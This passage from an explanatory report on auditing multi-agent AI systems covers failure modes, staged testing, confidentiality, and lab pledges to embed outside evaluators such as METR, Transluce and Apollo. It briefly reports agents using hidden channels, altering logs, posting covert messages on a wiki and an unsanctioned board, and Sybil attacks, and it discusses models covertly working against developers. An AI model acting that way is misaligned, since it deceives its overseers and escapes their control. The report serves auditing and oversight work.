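Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations that control every agent in their system. They list six ways such a system can fail, and each requires somewhat different evidence.

- In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's error spreads to others. Traces show the spread.
- In a communication failure, agents misread messages, lose information or go round in circles. Traces usually show this too.
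- In a monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same input. The auditor needs to know which model each agent uses.
- With conformity bias, agents reinforce an error instead of judging it independently. Planting an error is the clearest test.
- With a deficient theory of mind, an agent makes a wrong assumption about what another knows, as when the orchestrator assumes that the calculation worker has seen the freight cost.
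- With mixed motives, each agent does what suits its own task and the group does worse. The auditor has to compare results for the whole system.

They recommend using several kinds of evidence, including simulations, data from real use and deliberate attacks. They also recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. The auditor could test the supplier assistant on invented quotes first, then on old quotes from finished projects, and then on live work that a person double-checks. The auditor should take a new sample of traces at each stage, since real quotes may trigger failures that invented ones don't.

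Their guidance concentrates on unreliable agents and says little about deceptive ones, which they considered the smaller problem for most organisations in 2025. After the incidents of 2026, an auditor would want to add the tests for hidden channels and altered logs. The later Department of Industry report, from the same institute, goes further, covering covert messages and "Sybil attacks", in which one agent poses as many. An auditor working in an open environment therefore also needs to check how many agents there are.

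Other guidance deals with the auditor's working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard, AEF-1, which the research nonprofit Transluce plans to use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. An operator could combine these with the guidance on multi-agent systems, because a sound sampling plan helps little if the operator can suppress the result.

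### Cost and confidentiality

For a small system, most of the audit's cost is people's time. At the speed of the experts who labelled the Who&When runs, one reader needs about 27 hours for 60 traces, and adding a second reader doubles the total hours. Passing runs may take longer, because the reader doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Programs that search the logs cost much less, so the auditor should run them first.

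Using invented clients solves much of the confidentiality problem, because the traces then contain no secrets except the operator's. But testing claims about real use requires traces of real work, which the consultant's firm would have to agree to release and the auditor would have to protect. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that METR keeps from most of its own staff. An auditor of the supplier assistant could manage with fewer, perhaps one for the report, one for the operator's instructions and one for client data.

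The operator's own secrets are harder to handle, because the instructions it wants to protect may be the cause of a failure. If the operator has instructed the orchestrator to finish within ten minutes even if the checker hasn't replied, the auditor can't explain the skipped checks without revealing that instruction. Before the audit, the operator and auditor should agree on what the operator may redact, and that the auditor may say when a redaction affected a conclusion.

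### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic says it lets evaluators see more than the public because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. According to Reuters, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject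 to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and publishing rights similar to those of the middle tier. Even METR cannot see legally privileged information, customer data or the design of the models.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. According to OpenAI, assessors get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation requires.

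The terms are narrower than that list suggests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, with a handful of models and selected evaluations. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will have four months, but that OpenAI can withhold information for feasibility, security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to.

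NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) concludes that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but says the pilot doesn't meet the promise. The critics are right on this point, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

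Limited access can be adequate. To judge whether OpenAI's tests can detect deception, Transluce needs those tests and a good supply of transcripts, and it will get both. The limits matter more when an assessor doesn't yet know what to look for. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the agents' messages on the German wiki, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI staff had noticed an unsanctioned message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor who could talk only to approved employees might not have heard about the board.

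Other auditors should copy one provision in Transluce's terms. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Any refusal then becomes part of the scope statement. The full findings also go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see what OpenAI redacts.

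An evaluator's financial ties to the lab are a separate concern. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

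None of the tasks announced at OpenAI is an audit of a product that another company built on its models. An assessor might find that a model tends to pass on too much information, which would be useful to the software firm. But the assessor wouldn't examine the firm's instructions to its orchestrator or find out how often its checker fails to finish. To learn these things, the consultant's firm would still have to negotiate an audit with the software firm, and perhaps ask the provider for messages that the software firm can't read.
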